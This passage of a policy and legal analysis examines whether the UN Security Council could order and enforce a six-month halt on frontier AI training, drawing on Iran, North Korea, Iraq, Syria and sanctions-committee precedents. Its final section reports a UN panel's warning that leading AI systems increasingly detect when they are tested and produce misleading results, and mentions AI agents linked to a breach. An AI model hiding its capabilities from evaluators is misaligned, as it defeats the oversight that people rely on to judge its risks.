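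Russia's representative told the Council, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Russia argued that the three European countries had lost their right to use the procedure by violating the deal, and that all the restrictions ended on 18 October 2025. The claim that they lost their right has some basis. The Europeans had kept certain sanctions past the 2023 date for lifting them, and the International Court of Justice held in its Namibia opinion that a party which does not fulfil its own obligations cannot keep the rights that go with them.

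But the Europeans have the stronger case. They never left the deal, they kept those sanctions only after Iran had broken the deal's limits, and Resolution 2231 made a participant's notification the only condition for starting the process. If Russia could cancel a notification by accusing the sender of a breach, it would have the veto that the procedure was meant to remove.

### Sanctions without a committee or a panel

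Because of the dispute, only some governments apply the sanctions. The European Union and the United States do, but Russia and China don't accept that the sanctions exist, and have used their position on the Council to stop it from monitoring them.

The committee created by Resolution 1737 came back automatically, but it needed a chair, and Council members choose committee chairs like this one by consensus. In March 2026 Russia and China objected to holding a meeting on the subject, but they lost the vote 11 to 2 because the veto does not apply to procedural questions. They could still withhold their consent to a chair. The disagreement spread to the Council's other committees, and Pakistan's representative proposed separating the Iran post from the rest, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*.

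In April 2026 the UN Secretariat proposed eight candidates for the panel of experts, but Russia and China rejected them, according to diplomats cited in The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026). On 17 September the two countries vetoed an American draft to renew the panel's mandate for another year, although eleven members supported it. The mandate was due to end on 26 September, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026) reported that France and its allies may set up their own monitoring team, as other governments did after Russia ended the North Korea panel in 2024.

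Resolution 2231 protected the sanctions against a veto, but not the staff and renewals needed to apply them. A similar mechanism for AI would need to bring back both the halt and a working inspectorate, with its chair, budget and experts already agreed.

### Inspections after the strikes

The IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of June 2025 for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending co-operation with the agency. The Cairo agreement was meant to restore co-operation, but on 20 November Iran told the agency that the agreement no longer applied, according to an unofficial Persian text of an IAEA report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. This suggests that the threat of snapback led Iran to make a concession, which it withdrew once the sanctions returned, although the military attacks had already damaged its relations with the agency.

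Israel and the United States began a second war against Iran on 28 February 2026, again hitting nuclear sites. Since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station. In September the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council, its first such referral in 20 years. The double veto on the expert panel came about a week later.

Before the first attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. The IAEA has been unable to verify the stock for about 18 months. In its report of 13 November 2026, covered in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material from peaceful use, though this is not evidence that Iran has done so. At the board meeting that followed, Iran, Russia and China jointly declared that full inspections could resume only after the attacks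 and threats had ended, according to Israel National News' *Iran's enriched uranium raises alarm as Western powers demand inspections*.

Iran's foreign minister said in November 2025 that attacks on its plants had stopped the country from enriching uranium. A year later the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, had seen no sign that Iran was trying to repair or rebuild the damaged sites, the newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported. He said that without access he could not report on whether Iran was carrying out the Council's resolutions. Iran may therefore be complying with the Council's 2006 order, but if so, it is probably mainly because Israel and the United States destroyed much of its equipment, in campaigns the Council did not authorise.

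### Where the comparison with AI fails

Iran had no veto, and its government ran its only large enrichment programme. The Council could address its order to that government and ask other countries to withhold parts and money. A training halt would mainly restrict companies in the United States and China, and either country could veto the order and any later sanctions for defying it.

The Council also had a reason to single out Iran, which had hidden its enrichment work from inspectors. Japan and Brazil enrich uranium too, and the Council has never ordered them to stop. In the invented example, no developer has broken a rule or deceived anyone, so governments would have less reason than Iran had to think they deserved such a burdensome restriction. They might also find it less humiliating, because the Council would not be accusing anyone.

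The IAEA had been inspecting Iran for about three decades when the Council gave its order. Its inspectors could count the centrifuges at Natanz and weigh the uranium. The order also covered research, which was harder to check because in February 2006 Iran had stopped giving inspectors the wider access they needed to check workshops that held no nuclear material. AI has no such inspectorate, and much AI research would be as hard to observe as those workshops. The halt in the invented example partly avoids this problem by restricting only training runs above 10^26 operations, which need large data centres. It would not stop the smaller experiments that make later runs more efficient.

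Supply controls would also work differently for AI. Iran needed foreign materials to expand its enrichment program, so an export ban could slow it for years. A developer that already has enough chips can finish a training run without buying more, so an export ban during a six-month halt would come too late to affect that run.

The Council's timetable for Iran would be far too slow for a six-month AI training halt. Almost six months passed between the IAEA's referral and Resolution 1696, and another 145 days passed before the first sanctions. If the Council again took 145 days to impose sanctions after ordering a halt, a country that ignored the order would first face them about five weeks before the halt expired.

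## Do states carry out and obey binding Council orders?

Iran openly refused an order addressed to it alone. An order addressed to every state is more likely to fail without open refusal, because many governments never pass the laws it requires. The best figures on these missing laws come from Resolution 1540, on weapons of mass destruction. For both kinds of order, the Council needs monitors to report what states are doing, but the monitoring can end. North Korea has defied the Council for two decades, and the UN experts who monitored the sanctions against it lost their mandate in 2024. Iraq is the main counterexample, since it obeyed a Council order to give up its banned weapons in the 1990s, although few governments believed at the time that it had.

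### Missing laws under Resolution 1540

The committee that oversees Resolution 1540 keeps a table for each country, called a matrix, with fields for the measures the Council asked for. One field might record whether the country has a law against making biological weapons, and another whether it licenses sensitive exports. In its late 2022 review, the committee counted 56% of all fields across all countries as implemented. A Stimson Center article on the resolution's twentieth anniversary noted that the rate had risen by only "about 6 per cent" since 2016, and that the committee counts a field once a state has a measure to report, whether or not the measure works.

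The rates vary widely by region. Citing the same review, *Towards the Next Decade* (Bosman, 2024) gives a rate of 86% for Western European and similar states, unchanged since 2016, and 38% for African states, up from 30%. On border and export controls, African states improved by only 4% between the two reviews.

States were supposed to send their first reports by October 2004. In June 2024 the committee contacted the eight that still had not done so, according to a statement by its chair published by the United Nations. In March 2026 the number of states that had reported was still 185 out of 193, according to *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a What's In Blue briefing on the Council's work.

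Sending a report is also much easier than passing a law. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, says that six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations have export control legislation. It also describes a workshop in Costa Rica in April 2026, where more than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions worked on a national plan to carry out a resolution adopted 22 years earlier. Many governments have few officials to spare for this work. In a 2020 survey of national contact points, cited by the Stimson Center, many respondents had trouble with reporting and were unsure of their exact role. Only 34 of the 105 officials contacted replied, and the others may have been even less engaged.

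The committee can do little to speed this up. Its experts may not approach a government unless asked, and the Council set no penalties for states that haven't passed the required laws. In March 2026, three of the nine expert posts were vacant, and the committee had no chair because Council members were still arguing over who would lead which committee. Every committee member must consent to the experts' proposals. According to What's In Blue, Russia wants the experts under strict direction, while the United States has complained that one member's objections kept them from attending regional meetings.

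Much of the practical help depends on donors. Germany paid for the Costa Rica workshop, and UNODA says funding is increasingly constrained and competitive. Even written advice has been slow. In 2011 the Council asked the committee to consider preparing a technical guide for states, and the committee published its first one, on export controls, more than fourteen years later.

The committee does not need an annual vote to continue. Its current ten-year mandate also covers its experts, according to the United Nations, so no state can end the work of either by vetoing a renewal before 2032. But any committee member can still delay the committee's decisions by objecting.

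Most of these failures probably come from a lack of officials, money and interest, since few governments want terrorists to obtain nerve gas. A country with no nuclear industry and a small chemical sector may reasonably put other laws first. Smugglers can exploit this, because they need only one port with weak controls.

### North Korea's defiance

North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. In Resolution 1718 the Council ordered it to abandon its nuclear weapons, suspend its ballistic missile programme and carry out no more tests. The Council also banned trade with North Korea in heavy weapons, luxury goods and parts for these programmes. All fifteen members voted in favour, including China, North Korea's main trading partner. The North Korean ambassador immediately rejected the resolution and walked out.

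North Korea tested nuclear weapons again in 2009 and 2013, twice in 2016, and in 2017. The Council tightened the sanctions after each test and after some of the missile launches. In 2013 it restricted banking and the movement of cash, and in March 2016 it required states to inspect all cargo going to or from North Korea. In 2017 it banned North Korean exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles. That December it adopted Resolution 2397, which limited sales of refined petroleum to North Korea to 500,000 barrels a year and required states to send North Korean workers home within two years.

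All of these votes were unanimous, whereas support for the Iran sanctions fell over successive rounds. The Council's unanimity did not change North Korea's policy. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that the country had about 50 nuclear warheads.

The sanctions did hurt North Korea's economy. Its recorded exports fell by about 86% in 2018, according to South Korea's trade promotion agency. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, its leader, Kim Jong Un, offered to close nuclear facilities at Yongbyon if the United States agreed to lift the main sanctions of 2016 and 2017. President Trump thought the offer too small, and the talks collapsed. As with Iran, the Council's sanctions provided some leverage in negotiations, even though North Korea never obeyed the order behind them.

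A Panel of Experts, which the Council created in 2009, investigated how North Korea evaded the sanctions. In one early case, Panama stopped a North Korean freighter in July 2013 and found Cuban fighter jets and missile parts under thousands of tonnes of sugar. After the 2017 bans, the trade moved out to sea, where tankers pumped fuel into North Korean ships. The Panel reported an estimate that North Korea had exported 3.7 million tonnes of coal in the first eight months of 2019, although the Council had banned all its coal exports.

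In its last annual report, in March 2024, the Panel said it was investigating 58 suspected cyberattacks on cryptocurrency businesses since 2017, worth about $3 billion. It also cited one government's estimate that more than 100,000 North Koreans were still working in some 40 countries, over four years after the deadline for sending them home.

Many of these evasions needed help, or at least inattention, from people in other countries. The Stimson Center cites a 2021 commentary by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research body, on the lawyers and accountants who arrange North Korea's purchases and are often exempt from the rules that bind banks. These weak national laws helped a determined government defy the Council. But China and Russia, North Korea's two largest neighbours, mattered far more than countries that had never filed a report. Much of the coal went to Chinese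 waters, and both countries have enough officials to enforce the sanctions.

### How North Korea lost its UN monitors

The Council had to renew the Panel's mandate every year. On 28 March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, with thirteen members in favour and China abstaining, and the mandate ended on 30 April. Russia's ambassador argued that the sanctions were outdated and that the Council should set an end date for them. Western governments suspected another motive, because the Panel had begun to examine reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons for its war in Ukraine. Just before the mandate expired, UN monitors told the sanctions committee that debris from a missile that had hit Kharkiv came from a North Korean weapon.

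The veto left the sanctions in force, because ending them would take a new resolution. States must still obey them, but nobody investigates breaches on behalf of the whole Council.

In October 2024 eleven governments, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work outside the UN. Its first report, in May 2025, described North Korean shipments of shells and missiles to Russia, and Russian deliveries of petroleum well above the Council's limit. A second report that October covered cryptocurrency theft and North Korean computer workers who take remote jobs under false names.

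The new team can publish its findings without asking Russia or China, which had sometimes delayed or disputed the Panel's reports. But governments have no duty to answer the team's letters, even if they would have answered UN experts, and countries friendly to Russia can dismiss its findings as one side's view. The team is a fair substitute for the Panel in collecting evidence, but not in persuading governments that distrust Washington.

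### Iraq after 1991

The Council adopted Resolution 687 in April 1991, five weeks after a coalition led by the United States had driven Iraqi forces out of Kuwait. Iraq had to declare its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and let inspectors destroy them. It also had to give up any nuclear material usable in weapons. The Council created a Special Commission (UNSCOM) to oversee this disarmament with the IAEA, and gave it the right to inspect any site it chose. The Council had banned almost all trade with Iraq the previous August, and it promised to let Iraq export again once the weapons were gone.

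By the end of 1998 UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions, 690 tonnes of chemical agent and over 3,000 tonnes of ingredients for making more. In 1996 it demolished Al Hakam, a plant where Iraq had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin while claiming to make animal feed. The IAEA had shipped the last of the weapons-grade nuclear material out of Iraq in 1994.

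Iraq did not cooperate willingly. In September 1991 its forces trapped inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days because the inspectors would not hand back documents about the nuclear programme. Iraq denied until July 1995 that it had made biological weapons. A month later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan, and the government then produced crates of papers that it claimed he had hidden.

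Iraq's worst mistake was to destroy many weapons secretly in the summer of 1991 without keeping proper records. It could not prove afterwards that the weapons were gone, and the inspectors did not accept its word. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and did not return for almost four years. In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded, claiming that Iraq still had banned weapons.

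The United States and its allies then sent the Iraq Survey Group to find the weapons. It reported in 2004 that there were no stockpiles. Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991, and the group found no sign of a biological weapons programme after Al Hakam was demolished. Saddam had hoped to start again once the sanctions ended. The inspections had therefore worked better than the governments that backed them realised.

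The inspections in Iraq worked under conditions the Council has never been able to repeat. Iraq had just lost a war and accepted the terms as part of the ceasefire, and American aircraft could bomb it again if it refused. The embargo took away most of its income. Even so, the promise of sanctions relief lost its force in 1997, when US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright rejected lifting sanctions merely because Iraq had disarmed. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to listen in on Iraqi military communications, as Iraq had long alleged.

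The embargo hurt ordinary Iraqis. Food and medicine were exempt, but the country had little money to buy them until December 1996, when a programme began that let it sell oil for humanitarian supplies. A UNICEF survey in 1999 found that deaths of young children in southern and central Iraq had more than doubled, and many people concluded that sanctions had killed half a million children. In 2017 Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli argued in a medical journal that the Iraqi government had rigged the survey, since later surveys found no such rise. The number of deaths is therefore in serious doubt, but the hardship is well established, and two successive heads of the UN's humanitarian operation in Iraq resigned in protest at it.

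### How often UN sanctions work

The Council stopped imposing full trade embargoes because of what happened in Iraq. Since the mid-1990s it has used targeted sanctions, which freeze the money of named people, ban their travel, or cut off particular goods such as arms or diamonds. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium, a group of more than 50 scholars and officials, studied every case between 1991 and 2014. The cases comprised 23 country regimes, according to the Graduate Institute in Geneva, which hosts the data. The researchers split these into 63 episodes so they could judge a long-running case separately each time the Council changed its approach.

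The researchers also judged sanctions separately for each purpose. The Council may want to coerce a target into changing its behaviour, to constrain it by cutting off money or goods, or to signal that it has broken an international norm. The sanctions on North Korea were meant to do all three. The researchers counted sanctions as effective for a purpose if the Council had largely achieved it and the UN measures had contributed to that result.

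| Purpose | How often the sanctions were effective |
|---|---|
| Coerce a change in behaviour | 10% |
| Constrain or signal | 27% |

Libya is one of the few states the Council has successfully coerced. In 1999, seven years after the Council imposed sanctions over the Lockerbie bombing, Libya handed over the two suspects for trial, but only after Britain and the United States had agreed to a Scottish court sitting in the Netherlands instead of a trial in either country.

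These percentages rest on expert judgment. The UN almost never acts alone, so it is hard to separate the effects of its sanctions from those of American or European sanctions, mediation, or military force. The sample also leaves out governments that gave in before the Council imposed sanctions, which makes sanctions look less effective than they are. On the other hand, most of the targets were poor countries or armed groups in civil wars. The Council has never imposed sanctions on a permanent member, so the study has no example of the case that would matter most for AI.

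### Who would have to obey a training halt

A halt depends on far fewer states than Resolution 1540 does. To finish a run of 10^26 operations within a six-month halt, a developer would need about 16,000 chips, each continuously completing 400 trillion useful operations a second. (Newer chips are faster, so fewer would do.) In 2025 researchers at the University of Oxford counted 32 countries with data centres specialised for AI, and many of those sites are too small for such a run. A government with no such data centre could leave its laws unchanged for the six months without weakening the halt, because nobody could build one and fill it with chips in that time.

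Some of the 32 would still need attention, because a developer facing a halt at home might train its models abroad. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asia, where they could use Nvidia chips that the United States would not let them import into China. But officials could visit a few dozen governments and check that each had the power to shut a data centre, which the 1540 Committee could never do for 193 states and thousands of factories and ports. They should also count chips in operation, because counting laws on paper would repeat the weakness of the 56% figure.

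Defying a training halt would do far more harm than North Korea's defiance did. North Korea's bombs did not lead most other countries to build their own, partly because many of them had American protection. If China kept training during a halt, the United States would almost certainly resume too, and vice versa. The Council's tools would be little help. Its attempts to coerce much weaker targets have succeeded only one time in ten. Libya took seven years to give way, while a halt would last six months. The Council has a better record of constraining states, but an export ban on chips would probably come too late to matter during the halt.

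None of the conditions that led Iraq to disarm would apply to either country. Nobody has defeated them in war or could put them under an embargo, and both would refuse inspectors who could go anywhere. If they complied, it would be because they feared the model described in the trigger finding and each could see that the other had stopped.

That makes monitoring more important than punishment. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues compared five arms and export control arrangements in *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) to draw lessons for AI, and concluded that verification is essential. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, though a party to it, ran a large weapons programme that stayed secret until defectors exposed it. The United States later rejected a proposal to check compliance, partly to protect companies' trade secrets, and AI developers would raise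 the same objection.

New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, is a closer parallel to a halt binding the United States and China. Russia stopped inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation the following February, blaming Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would still respect the limits on warheads, but Wasil and colleagues note that this became harder to confirm. Each side could still watch the other's missile silos by satellite, but a satellite can show only that a data centre is drawing power, not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, which the halt would allow.

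Iraq's lost records suggest that a government that shut down a training run would need to keep chip logs that outsiders could check, because six months later it might have to prove that it had not resumed training. The Council could also prevent a veto from ending the monitoring while the halt was in force, as happened with the North Korea panel, by appointing the monitors for the full six months in the resolution that ordered the halt. Any renewal of the halt would have to renew the monitors too.

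## Can the Council let another body declare that the trigger has been reached?

A halt that has to wait for a Council vote may come too late, and a veto may prevent it. The Council could instead agree on the rules in advance and let a technical body decide when they apply. In the invented example, the body's report on the new model would start the six-month halt without another vote. Whether the Council may do this depends on how much of its power it would be delegating.

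### Reports, subsidiary bodies and delegation

In the most modest arrangement, the Council reads another body's report and then decides for itself, as it did after the IAEA reported Iran to it in 2006. The agency's findings mattered politically, but the Council was free to ignore them.

Under Article 29 of the Charter, the Council can also establish any subsidiary bodies it needs for its work. It has used this power to create its sanctions committees, the weapons inspection bodies for Iraq and the Yugoslavia tribunal. Some of these bodies only gather information, while others take decisions that states must obey.

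Delegation means giving another body a power that the Charter gives to the Council, along with some freedom to decide how to use it. The Council can delegate to one of its own subsidiary bodies, the Secretary-General, a regional organisation or a group of states. In 1999, for example, it authorised the NATO-led force KFOR to keep order in Kosovo.

A trigger finding could fit any of these arrangements. Any competent laboratory could find, as a matter of fact, that a model can carry out AI research without human help. Making that finding is an exercise of the Council's power only if a legal duty follows automatically.

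### The limits on delegation

The leading study of the subject is Sarooshi's *The United Nations and the development of collective security* (1999). He accepted that the Council can delegate its Chapter VII powers, but only with a clear mandate that states the delegate's powers and their purpose. The Council must also keep overall authority and control, which normally means the delegate reports to the Council and the Council can change or withdraw the mandate.

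Sarooshi's other condition is that the Council cannot delegate the power to determine that a threat to the peace exists. States gave that task to a body with a particular membership and voting rule. If another body could make the determination, it could make Chapter VII powers available without facing a veto.

A standing AI resolution could meet this condition if the Council made the threat determination itself, in general terms, when it adopted the resolution. The technical body would then decide only whether the facts met the resolution's criteria. How much judgment that takes depends on the criteria. Checking whether a model has completed a fixed list of research tasks is fact-finding, but a body that decided whether a model was "dangerous to humanity" would in effect be deciding whether a threat existed.

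Some lawyers reject the word "delegation" for military operations, because the Council has no troops and so is authorising states to do something it could not do itself. This objection matters less for an AI training halt, which the Council could order directly.

Others doubt that the Council's control is real. In 1990 the Council authorised force against Iraq in Resolution 678, with no end date and only a loose duty to report. The United States and Britain were still relying on it when they invaded in 2003. Niels Blokker showed in a 2000 article that the Council had learned since 1990 to attach time limits and firmer reporting duties to such authorisations.

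The best-known judicial test comes from two cases about Kosovo. In March 2000, children found unexploded cluster bombs, one of which killed a boy and badly injured his brother. Their father, Agim Behrami, blamed French troops in KFOR for not clearing or marking the site. Ruzhdi Saramati complained that KFOR had detained him for months without a proper legal basis. The European Court of Human Rights held in its *Decision as to the Admissibility of Application no. 71412/01* (2007) that the UN was responsible in both cases and that it had no jurisdiction over the UN. Mine clearance was the job of the UN's civilian mission, a subsidiary body, and KFOR was using delegated powers.

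For KFOR, the judges asked whether the Council had kept "ultimate authority and control" and delegated only operational command. They found that it had. The Charter allowed the delegation, the power was delegable, and the Council had delegated it explicitly and in advance. The mandate was precise enough, and KFOR's commanders had to report to the Council. This test is easy to pass, since KFOR met it even though NATO ran the force from day to day.

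Many scholars have criticized the decision. Larsen argues in *Attribution of Conduct in Peace Operations* that the court should have taken a different approach, and *A Credibility Gap* objects that it treated delegation and legal responsibility as the same thing, contrary to UN practice. British courts have nevertheless followed the decision, according to *What’s Wrong with Behrami and Saramati*. The critics are mainly concerned with who is responsible for a soldier's wrongdoing, so their arguments do not weaken the limits on what the Council may delegate.

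Responsibility would matter, though, to an AI company whose training run was shut down because of a faulty finding. If the UN was responsible, the company could not easily sue it, because the UN is immune from national courts. The company would have to sue the government that enforced the halt, and that government would argue that the Council had required it to act.

### The 1267 Committee

The Council's terrorism sanctions show how a small committee can bind every state. In Resolution 1267, adopted in October 1999, the Council ordered the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan, to hand over Osama bin Laden. Sanctions would begin on 14 November unless the Council decided before then that the Taliban had complied. The Council also created a committee of all its members, which has since kept a list of people and groups linked to Al-Qaeda and later to Islamic State. Every state must freeze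 the assets of anyone on the list, refuse them entry and stop arms from reaching them.

The 1267 Committee decides by consensus. When a state proposes a name, the committee adds it if no member objects within ten working days. Any of the fifteen members can block a listing, including those without a veto in the Council. China kept Masood Azhar, the leader of the Pakistani militant group Jaish-e-Mohammed, off the list for about ten years, until May 2019.

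The committee meets Sarooshi's conditions fairly comfortably. The Council itself determined that terrorism threatens the peace and wrote the criteria for listing, and the committee is made up of the Council's own members. An independent technical body would lack that last safeguard, so the Council would have to give it a tighter mandate.

The list also shows the danger of a binding finding that cannot be appealed. In October 2001 the committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, without telling him the evidence against him. The European Court of Justice ruled in 2008 that the EU's freeze on his assets was unlawful, partly because he had no chance to defend himself. The UN listing remained, but European governments risked losing their legal means of applying it.

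In response to such criticism, the Council created an independent Ombudsperson in 2009 to examine requests for removal. Since 2011, if the Ombudsperson recommends removing a name, the listing ends after 60 days unless every committee member agrees to keep it or one of them takes the question to the Council. The Council has let an independent official's recommendation take effect by default, though only to end a restriction.

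### A tribunal with powers the Council lacks

The Council created the Yugoslavia tribunal to try people for crimes, which the Council itself cannot do. In Tadić, the appeals judges explained that the Council had created the tribunal as a means of restoring peace and had not delegated any of its own functions to it. They cited a 1954 opinion of the International Court of Justice on a tribunal for disputes between the UN and its staff. The General Assembly had created that tribunal and had to accept its judgments, even though the Assembly is not a court.

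The Council could rely on the same reasoning to create a body of AI evaluators. Because diplomats cannot test models themselves, they could delegate the testing to this body and agree in advance to respect its results. The tribunal operated independently of the Council. In May 1999, during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, its prosecutor charged the country's serving president, Slobodan Milošević, without needing the Council's approval.

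However, the tribunal could not punish states. In the Blaškić case of 1997, the appeals judges held that they could order a government to produce documents and make a formal finding if it refused, but only the Council could decide what to do next. A standing AI resolution would give its technical body more influence than the tribunal had, because the body's finding would directly trigger a duty on every state.

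### Chemical weapons in Syria

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States and Russia then agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. On 27 September the executive council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the inspectorate for the Chemical Weapons Convention, adopted a programme for destroying the weapons. Hours later the Security Council unanimously decided in Resolution 2118 that Syria must comply with all aspects of the programme.

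The Security Council could read most of the programme when it voted, but the OPCW's executive council still had to set the intermediate deadlines for destruction, which it did that November. The Security Council had therefore agreed to make some details binding before anyone had written them. The delegation was small, because it covered only one country's arsenal and the final deadline was already fixed.

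In the same resolution, the Council determined that the use of chemical weapons anywhere was a threat to the peace, which is the kind of general finding a standing AI resolution would need. It also decided to impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria did not comply, but Russia insisted that any such measures would require a new vote.

Two years later the Council created a joint inquiry with the OPCW to identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. The inquiry blamed the government for several chlorine attacks and Islamic State for using mustard gas. In February 2017 Russia and China vetoed sanctions based on its findings. That autumn Russia vetoed the inquiry's renewal three times in less than four weeks. The first veto came two days before the inquiry reported that the Syrian government had carried out a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun, and the third blocked an extension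 of only 30 days.

In June 2018 the OPCW's member states, none of which has a veto there, voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers itself. Russia, which had been able to end the Council's inquiry, could not stop the OPCW from continuing the work. An AI evaluation body with its own treaty and membership would have similar protection. Its findings would start a halt only if a Council resolution already provided for one.

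### Sanctions that returned on a report

The closest precedents for an automatic trigger are two resolutions from the Bosnian war. In September 1994, Resolution 943 suspended some sanctions on Serbia and Montenegro because their government had closed its border with the Bosnian Serbs to everything except humanitarian supplies. If the Secretary-General reported that the government was no longer enforcing the closure, the sanctions would return on the fifth working day after the report, unless the Council decided otherwise.

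The Council used a similar clause in Resolution 1022 (1995), after the Dayton peace agreement. This time the report could come from the international civilian official overseeing the agreement or the commander of the NATO-led force. No one had triggered the clause by the time the Council lifted the sanctions for good in October 1996.

Under both resolutions, one person's report on the facts would have restored binding duties for every state, and no permanent member alone could have prevented this. These precedents are limited because the Council had already voted to impose those sanctions and was only suspending them, and because they applied to a government it had dealt with for years. An AI trigger would start a new restriction on countries the Council had never sanctioned.

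### Four designs for a training halt

Suppose the technical body in the invented example sends its report on 1 March. What happens next depends on which of four designs the Council has chosen.

After an **advisory finding**, Council members discuss the evidence, negotiate a text and vote on it. This raises no delegation problem, because the Council makes every decision itself. But any permanent member can veto the halt, including one whose company trained the model. Developers could also use the weeks of negotiation to begin new runs.

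In a **standing resolution**, the Council determines in advance that a threat exists and specifies the test, the threshold and the length of the halt. For example, if the technical body sent its report on Monday 1 March, the duty to stop might begin five working days later, on 8 March. The Council could cancel the halt during those days, but only with nine votes and no veto. The halt would end on 8 September unless the Council extended it. Opponents could not block the start, but they could obstruct the technical body's appointments or renewal beforehand, as Russia and China did with the Iran panel.

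In an **open-ended halt**, the Council votes after the report but sets no end date, so a permanent member can later keep the halt in place by vetoing a resolution to end it. David Caron called this the "reverse veto" in a 1993 article on the Council's legitimacy. He was concerned about measures such as the sanctions on Iraq, which the United States or Britain could prolong against the wishes of all the other members. The Council authorised KFOR on similar terms, for twelve months, "to continue thereafter unless the Security Council decides otherwise", and it is still in Kosovo. Snapback used a reverse veto to bring sanctions back.

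A reverse veto makes a halt durable, but it would probably deter the states whose votes are needed to adopt one. Britain or Russia, which have fewer frontier laboratories, could keep the halt on American and Chinese companies in place for years. The United States could also refuse to lift a halt that hurt China more. The design is also hard to reconcile with Sarooshi's condition of overall control, because one permanent member could keep the measure in force against the wishes of the other fourteen Council members. Caron proposed writing a different voting rule for termination into the original resolution. An AI resolution could use a version of this rule under which the halt ends once any nine Council members notify the president that they no longer support it. An expiry date is simpler and avoids an argument over whether members can contract out of the Charter's voting rules.

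With a **consensus committee**, the Council leaves the finding to a body like the 1267 Committee. If its fifteen members receive the report on 1 March, they have ten working days to object. One objection blocks the finding, so Latvia or Colombia could prevent the halt as easily as the United States. The design works tolerably for individual listings, where delay affects few people, but it is a poor choice for an emergency.

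The Council could reverse the committee's rule, so that the finding took effect unless all fifteen members rejected it. The World Trade Organization adopts dispute rulings this way, so a losing government cannot block one by itself. The member that most wanted the halt would never vote to reject the finding, so in practice this version would work like the standing resolution.

| Design | What starts the halt | Where a veto can strike |
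|---|---|---|
| Advisory finding | A Council vote after the report | The vote on the halt, and any extension |
| Standing resolution | The technical body's finding | Adoption of the resolution, early cancellation, any extension, and renewal of the rules or the body |
| Open-ended halt | A Council vote after the report | The vote on the halt, and any attempt to lift it |
| Consensus committee | The committee's agreement to the finding | Creation of the committee; after that, an objection by any of the fifteen members blocks the finding |

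Only the standing resolution, or a committee with the reversed rule, prevents a permanent member from blocking the halt after the other body makes its finding. Such an arrangement would probably be lawful if the criteria were narrow and the Council itself determined that a threat to the peace existed, although no court has ruled on a trigger of this kind. The permanent members would still have to adopt it.

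### Could the UN's Scientific Panel make the finding?

The obvious candidate within the UN is its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The founding resolution, the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives the panel 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They summarise existing research in one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, along with shorter briefs on particular subjects.

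This mandate leaves the Panel poorly suited to declaring that the trigger has been reached. The Panel has no right to obtain a model, enter a laboratory or run tests. The mandate excludes military AI, although the halt in the example covers government laboratories. A finding that automatically closed data centres would be hard to describe as non-prescriptive. The Assembly is due to review the Panel's terms during the session that begins in September 2027 and could widen them. The Security Council cannot rewrite the mandate of a body that the Assembly created, but it could ask the Panel for advice or appoint some of the same experts to a body of its own.

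The Panel has broad support, but not from the United States. The Assembly adopted the founding resolution without a vote. In February 2026 it approved the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and China and Russia in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). No country may have more than two members, and the United States and China have two each.

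In its first report, in July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) called the institutions needed for independent assessments of AI capabilities and risks "embryonic". It warned that leading systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested and at producing misleading results. A model might therefore have the ability that would trigger the halt without showing it in tests. The Panel also said it could not yet draw confident conclusions about the use of AI by non-state groups to make biological weapons, so it might struggle to determine whether one of the most widely discussed triggers had been reached.

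The report represents a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. This suits a survey of research, but governments would want to know exactly how many experts supported a finding that was used to close their companies' laboratories.

The Panel's first brief, on the Hugging Face attack, came out on 21 September, nine weeks after OpenAI linked its agents to the breach. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports figures from the brief for agents and messages that match those METR published in August, which suggests that the Panel relied at least partly on other people's investigations. Nine weeks is quick for a UN body, but it is more than a third of a six-month halt.

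Supporters of Council action could cite parts of the accompanying press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The Panel suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, and its findings do not need UN approval. But it neither predicted a severe loss of control nor treated that uncertainty as evidence that the systems would remain controllable. A yes-or-no trigger needs a more definite answer.

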